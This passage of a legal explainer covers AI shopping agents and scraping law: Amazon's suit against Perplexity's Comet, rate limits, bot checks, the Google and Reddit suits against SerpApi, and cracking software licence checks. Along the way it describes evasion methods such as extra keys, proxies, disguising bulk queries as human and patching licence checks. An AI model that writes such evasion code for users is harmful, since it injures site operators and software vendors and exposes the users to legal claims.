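According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity argued on appeal that the injunction would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users choose to install. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla filed a brief supporting Perplexity. At the June hearing, the judges seemed unconvinced. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) describes them challenging Perplexity's comparison between prompting Comet and searching in Safari or Chrome.

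The Ninth Circuit judges nevertheless ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026 and threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on how Comet works. The browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* points out.

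The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith read this word as covering people and companies but not software, so the assistant cannot itself access anything. He concluded that the user accesses Amazon. On that reading, Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not matter whether Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, and *Power Ventures* did not apply. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, because it feared that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent. The California claim failed for the same reason. Although California's statute also covers *causing* access, the court again identified the user as the person responsible.

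Software is not a person, but a company can access a computer through software it controls, and Perplexity's servers were choosing the assistant's steps. Amazon petitioned for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that the panel had failed to defer to the district court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the petition, complaining that the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). This seems the strongest objection to the ruling. If who accessed Amazon depends on whose machine sends the request, a company can change the answer by moving part of its program onto the customer's computer while making the same decisions on its own servers.

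The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request on 10 September, but its August opinion is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result and noted that the court had distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. The panel limited its holding to the evidence before it and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

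### Where the case stands

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon alleges a mismatch between what Perplexity told the judges and what its servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers played a larger part than the panel believed, the August ruling may no longer protect Perplexity.

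Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could avoid the difficulty in the August ruling, since an employee is a person and can access a computer. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the case but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

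Amazon turned to its contract with shoppers in September, when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to stop offering Amazon through it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. As Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* notes, those conditions bind the shopper and not Meta, although all of Amazon's stated complaints were about Meta.

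### The user's own password, a borrowed one and a ban

The August ruling helps companies that supply agents far more than it helps someone who runs his own script. The owner of the comparison site cannot argue that somebody else accessed the retailer's computer, because he told the program to sign in with his password on his machine. In comments appended to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users. The panel's concern about criminal liability for users suggests that it would not welcome such claims, but it did not rule them out.

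As long as the owner uses his own password and has heard nothing from the retailer, his risk is still mostly contractual. He could lose the account, which may cost him more than any damages if his business depends on the trade discounts. An account holder's consent also doesn't excuse him from breaking terms he agreed to himself. Ropes & Gray give the example of BrandTotal, which lost to Meta in 2022 for automatically collecting Facebook and Instagram data in breach of Meta's terms.

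Suppose instead that he has no trade account and a friend lends him hers. She probably breaches her contract with the retailer by sharing the password. If he has never accepted the retailer's terms, he may not be in breach of contract, though the retailer could accuse him of interfering with her contract. Under the CFAA, he can cite *Power Ventures* to argue that her permission is enough until the retailer objects, but the court said only that Power arguably had permission at that stage.

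*United States v. Nosal*, which the Ninth Circuit also decided in 2016, illustrates the danger. David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry to start a competing business, and two colleagues left to join him. The firm revoked all three people's access to its database, but the colleagues kept searching it with the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to share it. The court upheld Nosal's conviction by two votes to one. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, objecting that the majority's reasoning could make criminals of people who share passwords with their families. The majority replied that the assistant had no power to restore access that Korn/Ferry had already revoked. A friend's password would therefore give the owner little legal protection after the retailer has banned him.

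If the retailer sends a letter closing his account and forbidding him to return, signing in again risks a CFAA claim as well as a contract claim. He cannot safely get around the ban by opening an account in another name, because under *Power Ventures* technical evasion does not excuse liability. The 2022 charging policy would not protect him after such a letter either.

There is more room for argument if the retailer's letter tells the customer to switch off the script but lets him go on buying by hand. He could argue that he still has permission to enter and that the letter restricts only how he does so, much as the rule Van Buren broke restricted only the purpose of his access. The retailer would reply that it has withdrawn permission for any automated entry. *Power Ventures* does not settle this, because Facebook had shut Power out completely. The safer course is to stop the script and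 ask the retailer for written permission.

If he pastes the letter into a conversation with an assistant and asks for code to carry on, it has most of the relevant facts, but it should still check what the letter forbids.

### The Computer Misuse Act 1990

In Britain the same dispute falls under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution need not prove damage or financial loss, and the maximum sentence is two years' imprisonment. Unlike the CFAA, the Act gives the injured company no right to sue, so a British retailer would have to sue for breach of contract or bring another civil claim.

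The Act is clearer than the CFAA about whose consent counts. Under section 17(5), access is unauthorised if a person is not entitled to control access of the kind in question and lacks consent from someone who is. In the *Allison* extradition case (1999), the House of Lords took "control" to mean the power to authorise and forbid. A retailer that runs its own servers would normally have that power over access to its trade prices. Being able to share his password does not obviously entitle a customer to admit others. Perplexity's argument from user consent therefore looks weaker in Britain than in California, although a British court might still agree that the customer is the one using the computer.

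*Allison* also suggests that a written or spoken instruction can limit authorisation. An American Express employee could open customers' accounts across the system but had permission to open only those assigned to her. The Lords held that opening the others was unauthorised, though no technical barrier stopped her. On a purely code-based reading of the CFAA, she might not be liable.

Breaching a site's terms is not necessarily a crime in Britain. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew his access was unauthorised, which is difficult when the only evidence is that he ticked a box accepting the terms years ago. The terms may also restrict what he does with the data without withdrawing consent to access. A cease-and-desist letter makes knowledge much easier to prove, and it may settle whether the site's owner consents to access by a script.

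The Act can also apply before anyone runs the code. Under section 3A, a person commits an offence by making or obtaining a program or other article intending to use it to commit an offence under section 1. If the letter clearly withdrew the owner's permission and he asks an assistant for a new script to get back in, he could commit this offence when he receives the code, even if the script never works.

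## Getting round rate limits and bot checks

The retailer also offers an official data feed. Anyone can register for a free key, a code that identifies the account with each request. The terms allow each business one account and 500 requests a day, and businesses can pay for more requests. The owner of the price-comparison site tracks 3,000 products, so his script soon starts to fail, and he asks an assistant to fix it.

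One fix is to work within the cap. When a client sends too many requests, the server normally refuses them with the status code 429 and may state how long to wait. A well-behaved script waits that long and tries again. If no time is given, the script *backs off*, doubling its wait after each refusal. It can also queue requests and release them at a steady pace, and *cache* prices, keeping a local copy instead of requesting them again. Caching would help this owner most. If only 400 of his products change price often, he can check those daily and use the other 100 requests each day to check the remaining 2,600 products once every 26 days.

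The alternative is to hide who is sending the requests. A site counts requests by account, key or network address, so someone who uses several gets several allowances. Similar disguises can defeat a *bot check*, a test, such as a CAPTCHA picture puzzle, that separates human visitors from programs.

An assistant cannot always tell from the code whether a user is evading a limit or check. A company with two subsidiaries may be entitled to two keys, and a developer may route a request through another country to see what customers there see. The assistant can ask what the limit applies to and whether the site's operator has agreed to the extra accounts. Evasion is much clearer if the user wants the operator to believe that the requests come from different people.

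### Why a cap is legally awkward

A rate limit permits access but restricts the amount. The owner's 501st request of the day is for the same kind of information as his 500th, and he may send it tomorrow. Contract law applies easily, since he accepted the feed's terms when he registered and breaches them as soon as he opens another account. The retailer can also prove a loss more easily than it could against an ordinary scraper, because it has a price list for larger allowances.

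The CFAA is a poor fit. The test in *Van Buren* is whether the gate is up or down, but this cap blocks the owner after 500 requests and lets him back in at midnight. The retailer could argue that a server's refusal is exactly the kind of technical barrier the statute protects. The owner has the better argument, because he is entitled to every price in the feed and the cap only limits how fast he gets them. The Justice Department's charging policy also helps him, because the cap does not unconditionally bar him from any part of the feed.

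A site has a stronger claim against someone it has blocked outright. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), 3Taps was copying classified ads from Craigslist and republishing them. Craigslist sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps continued through other addresses and proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from. 3Taps argued that a site open to the public cannot shut out one visitor. Judge Charles Breyer, of the federal court in northern California, disagreed and refused to dismiss the CFAA claim. He accepted that an IP block is easy to evade, but thought it clearly signaled that the site's owner had withdrawn permission. The companies settled in 2015, and 3Taps agreed to pay $1 million.

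*3Taps* is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's later ruling in *hiQ*. If a page is open to everyone, blocking one visitor's address does not obviously make it a restricted page. Ropes & Gray read *hiQ* as leaving room for CFAA claims against scrapers who get round "generally applicable" restrictions such as passwords, and a block aimed at a single company is not generally applicable. *3Taps* is more useful to a site whose pages require a login, or one that sues outside the Ninth Circuit. Even in those cases, an automatic "too many requests" message is weaker evidence of a ban than a lawyer's letter, because the server sends it to anyone who makes requests too quickly.

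State law may be less forgiving. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge let the biography site Famous Birthdays pursue a claim against Passes, an influencer-marketing company, under California's computer-access statute. The judge considered it enough for the claim to continue that Famous Birthdays had alleged Passes acted "without permission" by bypassing technical measures.

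### Harm to servers

Many sites limit requests to protect their servers, so evading those limits may support a claim for trespass to chattels. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the auction-comparison site Bidder's Edge sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay blocked 169 IP addresses that Bidder's Edge was using, and Bidder's Edge turned to proxies. Its traffic never exceeded 1.53% of eBay's requests, and eBay had no evidence of physical damage or lost customers. Judge Ronald Whyte granted an injunction anyway. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was depriving eBay of some of its server capacity, and that if eBay had to tolerate one such program, others would follow until the system suffered.

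The California Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employees at a time, and switched to other computers when Intel tried to block him. The court ruled for him by four votes to three because his emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down. The time employees spent reading the emails did not count as harm to the computers. His evasion of the block did not make up for the missing harm, which is a problem for any site that wants to treat evasion as trespass in itself. The majority accepted *eBay* only as a case about a threatened overload.

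If the owner of the comparison site used six keys up to their limits, he would send 3,000 requests a day, or about one every 29 seconds, which is too few to noticeably slow any ordinary retailer's server.

### False accounts that obtain a paid service

He runs a greater risk if he lies to get something the retailer sells. Federal wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically, and carries up to 20 years in prison. The CFAA also punishes people who, intending to defraud, access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation, and obtain something of value. Congress excluded cases where the offender gained only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. This exception would cover someone who borrowed a little processing power, but it might not cover the owner, because he also takes data.

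The wire-fraud statute has no such threshold, though well-publicized prosecutions involve large sums. Charles O. Parks III opened accounts with two cloud-computing companies under various personal and corporate identities and persuaded them to give him large allowances and defer his billing. He mined cryptocurrency on their machines and left about $3.5 million unpaid. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and a federal court in New York sentenced him in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison.

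A few duplicate free accounts are far from that. If the owner uses his real name on all of them, he may not have made any false statement, unless he had to confirm that he had no other account. But when someone asks for code that invents names and payment details to renew a free trial, the deceit is part of the request.

### Google's claim that a bot check is a copyright lock

Website owners have recently turned to section 1201, arguing that a bot check is an access control because a program must pass it before it can read the copyrighted material on the page. An early version of this argument succeeded in 2007, when a California federal court found that Ticketmaster would probably win a section 1201 claim against RMG Technologies, which sold software that got past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA. The largest test so far is Google's lawsuit against SerpApi, a Texas company that runs automated Google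 searches and sells the results.

Google's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 19 December, concerns SearchGuard, a system Google launched that January after tens of thousands of hours of work. When a query comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends the visitor's browser a small program to run. An ordinary browser runs it and returns the required information without the visitor noticing, but software that sends queries in bulk typically can't, so it gets no results. Google alleges that SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of queries a day, disguises them as human ones, and has passed one browser's clearance to other machines. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) estimates that this would be roughly 1.5% to 6.5% of Google's traffic, at least as large a share as Bidder's Edge had of eBay's.

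Google nevertheless brought no claim for trespass or breach of contract. It sued only for circumvention and for trafficking in a circumvention service, where the $200 minimum applies to each violation. In SerpApi's July 2026 statement, chief executive Julien Khaleghy calculated that Google's figures implied a minimum of $7.06 trillion and argued that Congress could not have intended this. Nobody expects SerpApi, with a few million dollars of revenue, to pay trillions, but the same arithmetic could hurt a small scraper. If a court counted every page separately, a script that got past a retailer's bot check 300 times in one night would cost its owner at least $60,000.

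SerpApi moved to dismiss the case in February 2026, arguing that Google could not sue because it does not own the copyright in the content its results display. SerpApi also denied circumventing anything. Search Engine Journal's *SerpApi Challenges Google's Right To Sue Over SERP Scraping* quotes Khaleghy's claim that SerpApi visits pages open to any browser and does "not break encryption". SerpApi's March 2026 press release repeats an appeals court's analogy from a decision about printer cartridges, that a lock on the back door of a house does not control access if the front door has no lock.

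The statute's definition gives Google a reasonable reply. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, someone must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Human visitors to Google do go through the check, although for almost all of them the browser answers it automatically. The harder questions for Google are what the check protects and who authorised it.

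### Two dismissals in California

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed both claims on 20 July 2026 because of those two questions. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains that Google had said only that its results often include a "Knowledge Panel", an information box that may contain licensed photographs. SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work when a page of results has no copyrighted content, and Google cannot bring that part of the claim again. When a page does have such content, SearchGuard must operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google had licences to display the photographs, but it had not told the court what the licence terms were on protecting them.

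The judge rejected much of SerpApi's defence. She held that anyone injured by a violation may sue, whether or not they own the copyright, and that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. She also held that a company can violate the trafficking ban by providing a circumvention service, even if it doesn't sell the technology. A site that does own its content could therefore use her reasoning against a scraper.

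Google amended its complaint against SerpApi on 10 August. Search Engine Journal's *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* reports that one partner's licence required commercially reasonable efforts to protect content from outside access, and another barred third parties from downloading it. Google also cited its agreement with Reddit and its own privacy policy, in which it promises to protect photographs and reviews that users upload.

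SerpApi's August 2026 motion to dismiss challenged each of these. It argued that Google had paraphrased the contracts instead of quoting them, and that a duty to prevent "unauthorized access" might only mean keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers. SerpApi also argued that anyone can save an image from Google's results, so Google would be in constant breach if the ban on downloads meant what Google claimed. Google's examples of licensed material were photographs of two baseball players, and SerpApi said the one of Babe Ruth dated from 1921 and was in the public domain.

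On 9 November the judge dismissed the case again. Novaknown reports that none of the four sources persuaded her and that she called the claims about one partner "bare and conclusory". Weld (2026) reports in *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit* that Google also failed to show that the material was creative enough for copyright. The judge gave Google until 30 November to amend once more. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, called the decision a major win for SerpApi and thought the case might be near its end, but the decision did not make scraping lawful.

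The retailer would be better placed than Google if it took its own product photographs and runs its own bot check, because it would need nobody else's permission to protect them. The owner of the comparison site can still say that he wants only prices, but that defence is weaker under section 1201 than in a copyright claim, because the section bans bypassing an access control regardless of what he copies afterwards.

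### Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit had sued two months before Google, on 22 October 2025, in the federal court in Manhattan. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses SerpApi, two other data companies (Oxylabs and AWMProxy) and Perplexity of "industrial-scale" circumvention. Unusually, Reddit is suing over the circumvention of another company's access control. It alleges that SerpApi got past Google's SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity used the posts to answer its users' questions.

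Perplexity replied that it had only bought data. It argued that section 1201 does not make a company liable for another company's circumvention and that too many steps separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, Oxylabs said that no company should claim ownership of public data that does not belong to it.

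Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the case against SerpApi and Perplexity to proceed, in a ruling reported on 31 July 2026. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, called his interpretation of the DMCA broad. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that a check cannot control access to something any human may read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a front door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not other visitors. The comparison answers the argument that a lock must keep everyone out, though it is imperfect because SearchGuard admits any stranger who uses an ordinary browser.

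He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries. A customer who uses someone else's bypass service can therefore be liable alongside the company that built it. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit ruled days later that Perplexity's shopping assistant did not itself access Amazon, though under a different statute.

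Engelmayer dismissed a claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard controls who reaches the content, not what they do with it. He dismissed claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted by copyright law, but let a conspiracy claim continue. Reddit could seek damages because SerpApi's service had allegedly removed Perplexity's reason to pay for a licence. He also accepted that Reddit had alleged harm to its reputation, since the scraping undermined users' ability to delete posts about subjects such as addiction and mental health.

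The judge in Reddit's case distinguished the July ruling against Google on the question of authority, because Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google. He reasoned that copyright owners did not need to approve SearchGuard by name if they had broadly authorised measures to control access. He also thought some multi-sentence excerpts were probably creative enough for copyright, and Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts itself. Google later relied on its agreement with Reddit in California and still lost. The outcomes may differ partly because the two companies pleaded their cases differently, but the judges also seem to disagree about how much permission a court can infer from a licence. Both were deciding whether the claims could go forward, and neither has found that SerpApi broke the law.

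### Robots.txt and plain rate limits

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that even a robots.txt file was an access control. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025, holding that Ziff Davis had not plausibly alleged that the file effectively controls access or that OpenAI had circumvented it. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes the decision as the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation.

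None of these decisions concerned a plain rate limit. A cap that appears only in a site's terms resembles robots.txt, since nothing stops a program from exceeding it. If the server enforces a cap of 500 requests a day, the user can still get the same material the next day, so a court could reasonably regard the cap as a control on volume rather than access.

Using extra keys may not count as circumvention either. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that a company that logged in with someone else's valid password had bypassed the owner's permission but not the technical protection itself. A user with a second valid key could make a similar argument. The argument would be harder to make for a user who passed a bot check by pretending to be human, which both Engelmayer and Gonzalez Rogers were willing to treat as circumvention.

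### The BOTS Act

Congress has directly protected purchase limits on event tickets. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people may buy. It covers public events such as concerts and sports at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also bans reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the circumvention, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the Act through civil suits, and they don't have to prove that the buyer lacked authorisation to enter the site or that the page contained a copyrighted work. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation.

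In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, and several related companies and executives. The agency alleged that over 14 months they bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. They allegedly used thousands of accounts, some in invented or borrowed names, and software that disguised their network addresses. For one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, they allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, despite a limit of six per buyer. That averages fewer than six per account, so a check on each account separately could have missed the violation.

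Key Investment Group denied using bots, but that may not help it. Despite its name, the BOTS Act bans circumvention by any means, so employees using false accounts could violate it too. Unlike section 1201, the Act does not ban making the software, so a programmer who writes a ticket-buying tool for someone else and has no part in the purchases or resales might not violate it. If the tool gets past a CAPTCHA, the programmer could still face a section 1201 claim like the one Ticketmaster brought against RMG.

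## Disabling a software licence check

A photo-editing program requires a licence key during installation and sends the key to its vendor's server each time it starts. If the server does not confirm the key, the program closes. Three people ask an assistant to make the program run without this confirmation. A designer bought a permanent licence but has lost her key. A student is on the last day of a free 30-day trial and wants another month. An uploader wants to remove the check and post the modified copy on a file-sharing site. Some years later the vendor shuts down the server, and the owner of the price-comparison site, who also bought a permanent licence, asks for the same change.

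One patch might satisfy all four, but their legal positions are very different. Each has probably clicked through a licence agreement that forbids modifying the program, so the patch would probably breach its terms in every case. It may also infringe the vendor's copyright, and it may violate section 1201 if the licence check is an access control. The CFAA is barely relevant, because they are all changing a program on their own computers.

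### *MDY v. Blizzard*

The Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) is the clearest American decision on when breaking a software licence also infringes copyright. Blizzard runs World of Warcraft, an online game in which players advance through 70 levels. In 2005 Michael Donnelly, a player and programmer, wrote Glider, a program that played the early levels for him. His company, MDY, sold it for $15 to $25 and had taken in $3.5 million by September 2008.

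Blizzard responded in September 2005 with Warden, which scans a player's computer for bots before letting the player connect and keeps checking during the game. Blizzard used it to ban most Glider users. MDY then changed Glider so that Warden rarely detected it, and charged $5 a month for the extra protection. Donnelly wrote in an email that the strategy was to make it "bad business" for Blizzard to keep updating its detection code. Blizzard says it was spending $940,000 a year on complaints about bots. In October 2006 its lawyer visited Donnelly's home and threatened to sue, so MDY sued first, asking a court to declare Glider lawful. The trial court instead entered a $6.5 million judgment against MDY and Donnelly.

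Blizzard argued under copyright law that anyone playing with Glider was copying the game without permission, and that MDY was helping them do it. A computer copies a program into its memory to run it, and that copying requires the copyright owner's permission. Blizzard gave players that permission in a licence, but its terms of use banned bots.

The players were licensees rather than owners of their copies, so they could not rely on the rule that lets an owner make any copy essential to running a program. The Ninth Circuit treats a customer as a licensee if the vendor calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use. Blizzard's agreements did all three, as most commercial software licences do.

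Judge Consuelo Callahan nevertheless rejected Blizzard's theory. She distinguished *conditions*, which limit the scope of a licence, from *covenants*, which are promises about how the licensee will behave. Someone who violates a condition is copying outside the licence and may infringe copyright, while someone who violates a covenant still has a licence and has only broken a contract. She classed the ban on bots as a covenant because nothing in Blizzard's terms made the licence depend on obeying it. Under Delaware law, which governed the agreement, courts also prefer to read ambiguous terms as covenants.

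Blizzard's claim would have failed even with better drafting. Callahan held that a breach infringes copyright only if it also involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. She borrowed another court's example of a publisher who licenses someone to make one copy of a book but forbids him to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading those pages would only breach the contract, because copyright doesn't give the owner control over reading. Glider users similarly breached their contract without infringing copyright, since Glider neither copied nor altered the game.

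Without this requirement, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it. It would have good reason to try, because a copyright owner can seek up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each work instead of proving its actual loss.

The photo editor's users are more exposed to a copyright claim than Glider's customers because a patch alters the program itself. Callahan gave Blizzard's ban on derivative works as an example of a term that users would infringe copyright by breaking, because the right to adapt a work belongs to the copyright owner. The photo editor's vendor could make the same argument about its ban on modifications. A user could reply that changing a few instructions does not create a new work, but he has still made an altered copy that the licence did not allow.

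Blizzard also accused MDY of wrongfully inducing players to break their contracts. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt this claim, but sent it back for trial because the evidence on whether MDY had acted improperly was mixed. For example, Blizzard's terms did not explicitly ban bots when Donnelly wrote Glider. A programmer can therefore face a lawsuit for supplying a tool even if its users breach only the terms of service.

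### When a licence check is an access control

MDY did lose under section 1201's ban on trafficking. Callahan treated the game as three things: the code on a player's disk, the individual images and sounds, and the live experience of playing. Warden did not control access to the first two, because a player could open those files without connecting to Blizzard. But nobody could play the live game without passing Warden's checks, and MDY had marketed Glider as a way past them. Callahan upheld an injunction against MDY on this ground, though she vacated the money judgment.

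The Sixth Circuit's *Lexmark Int'l v. Static Control Components* (2004) is the best authority for arguing that a licence check is not an access control. SerpApi later used the decision's comparison with an unlocked front door against Google. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges to customers who agreed to use them once and return them. A chip in each cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which would not print unless the code was right. Static Control sold an imitation chip to companies that refilled the cartridges. Lexmark claimed that its code exchange controlled access to the software that ran the printer, and a trial court ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip.

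Judge Jeffrey Sutton, writing for the majority, vacated that order. The chip prevented people from using the printer's software, but Lexmark had not encrypted it, so anyone who bought a printer could read and copy it from the printer's memory. Sutton distinguished the software from games and films, which produce protected sounds and images when they run, because it only fed paper and controlled a motor. Judge Gilbert Merritt, who agreed with the result, wanted to require proof that the defendant intended piracy. He feared that carmakers could otherwise use lock-out chips to control the whole market for replacement parts.

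This reasoning gives the photo editor's users a plausible defence. If the vendor left the code readable on the users' disks, the check controls only whether the program runs. Most of what the program displays is the users' own photographs, though the vendor would reply that its menus and bundled artwork are protected too.

However, courts have been less sympathetic in cases about licence keys. Synopsys licenses microchip-design software that must obtain a key from a licence server before it will run. In *Synopsys, Inc. v. AzurEngine Technologies, Inc.*, it claimed that a San Diego start-up had used counterfeit keys more than 15,000 times. Judge Larry Burns of the federal court for southern California granted a preliminary injunction in August 2019. He held that the key system was an access control because the software would not run without a key, and added that every court to consider similar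 systems had reached the same conclusion.

Sutton and Burns define "access" differently in the two decisions. For Sutton, a buyer who can read the code already has access to it, while for Burns a customer without a key has no access because he cannot run it. A California court would probably follow Burns, though the point is not settled even there. Callahan relied on *Lexmark* when she held that Warden did not protect game code already on a player's disk.

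### Whether the user has to infringe copyright

Even if a licence check is an access control, what the user does after getting past it may still matter. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain sold garage-door openers with remote controls that sent a different code each time. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the same doors. Chamberlain accused Skylink of trafficking, arguing that the changing codes controlled access to copyrighted software inside the opener.

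The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink. Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004) explains that the court read section 1201 as giving copyright owners new grounds for suing but no new property right. A plaintiff must therefore show a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and a right that copyright protects. A homeowner who opens his own garage does not infringe any such right. The court worried that without this requirement, a manufacturer could force its customers to buy its accessories, and a person who disabled a burglar alarm in a house containing books might violate copyright law.

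Callahan declined to follow *Chamberlain* in *MDY*. She pointed out that the statute's definition of circumvention includes unscrambling a work, which may let someone watch a film without copying it. Congress had also created a process for exempting people whose uses do not infringe, which would be unnecessary if they were never liable. She thought Congress wanted to protect businesses that charge for access, such as pay-per-view services, and that worries about overreach were mostly for Congress to address.

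Her reading fits the words of the statute better than the Federal Circuit's. The result is harsher for paying customers, because the two courts also disagree about what it means to circumvent "without the authority of the copyright owner". Under *Chamberlain*, permission to use the software is enough, whereas *MDY* requires permission to circumvent the lock. The designer and the owner of the comparison site both bought the right to use the photo editor, but neither has the vendor's permission to disable its licence check.

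### The lost key

AzurEngine tried a defence similar to the designer's, saying that a Chinese business partner had claimed to give it valid access to Synopsys's software. Burns answered that even a valid licence would not have allowed AzurEngine to use counterfeit keys. By the same reasoning, the designer risks a section 1201 claim if she makes a false key or removes the check, even though she paid in full and the vendor has lost no sale.

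The damages could far exceed any harm. In another Synopsys case, each use of a counterfeit key counted as a separate act of circumvention. If a court treated each opening of the patched program the same way, and the designer opened it 250 times in a year, the minimum of $200 per act would come to $50,000. The statute lets a court reduce the award if she had no reason to know she was violating it, but that would be hard to argue if she had asked specifically for code to bypass a licence check.

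She has no such problem if she uses her real key, because the vendor intended her to enter it. An assistant can help her search old emails and backups for the key, or draft a message to the vendor with her proof of purchase. It cannot verify that she ever had a key, and someone who never paid could tell the same story, but this kind of help would be of little use to that person.

In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation*, a default judgment from November 2024, the Northern District of California counted each use as a separate act. Sunlune, a chip-design company, had licensed three Synopsys programs but used counterfeit keys to run extra copies and a fourth program it had not licensed. Synopsys asked for $27.5 million, the statutory maximum of $2,500 for each of 11,000 acts. Judge Beth Labson Freeman considered the maximum appropriate and said she could not conceive of "a more egregious violation"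 of the ban on circumvention. Sunlune had destroyed evidence and carried on after Synopsys sued. It also failed to hire a lawyer, so nobody properly contested the claims.

Synopsys had also sued Sunlune for breach of contract over the same conduct, but it did not ask for separate contract damages because the statutory award would cover its lost revenue. The statutory claim was worth much more to Synopsys than the contract claim.

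### The expired trial

The student's licence ends after 30 days. If he keeps running the program, his computer copies it into memory without the vendor's permission, which is much closer to infringement than anything Glider's users did. Callahan wrote in a footnote to *MDY* that a licensee who continues using a work without paying arguably infringes copyright, because payment is connected to every commercial copyright licence. The time limit on a free trial is how the vendor gets people to pay.

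The student would probably also violate section 1201 in the Ninth Circuit by removing the check. *Chamberlain* would not help him much elsewhere, since he would be using the patch to make unauthorised copies. He could also face a fraud claim if he lied to get access. Lexis Legal News (2017) reports that a California judge let Synopsys pursue a claim that Ubiquiti, a network-equipment company, had gained access to Synopsys's software through fraud.

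Unlike the designer, the student has not paid for what he wants. An assistant can reasonably suggest asking for a longer trial or a student discount, or using a free photo editor.

### The cracked copy

The uploader infringes the vendor's rights to copy and distribute the program when he posts it, whatever the licence agreement says. He cannot rely on the distinction between conditions and covenants, or on *Chamberlain*. He may also be trafficking, because he is offering the public a version with its access control removed.

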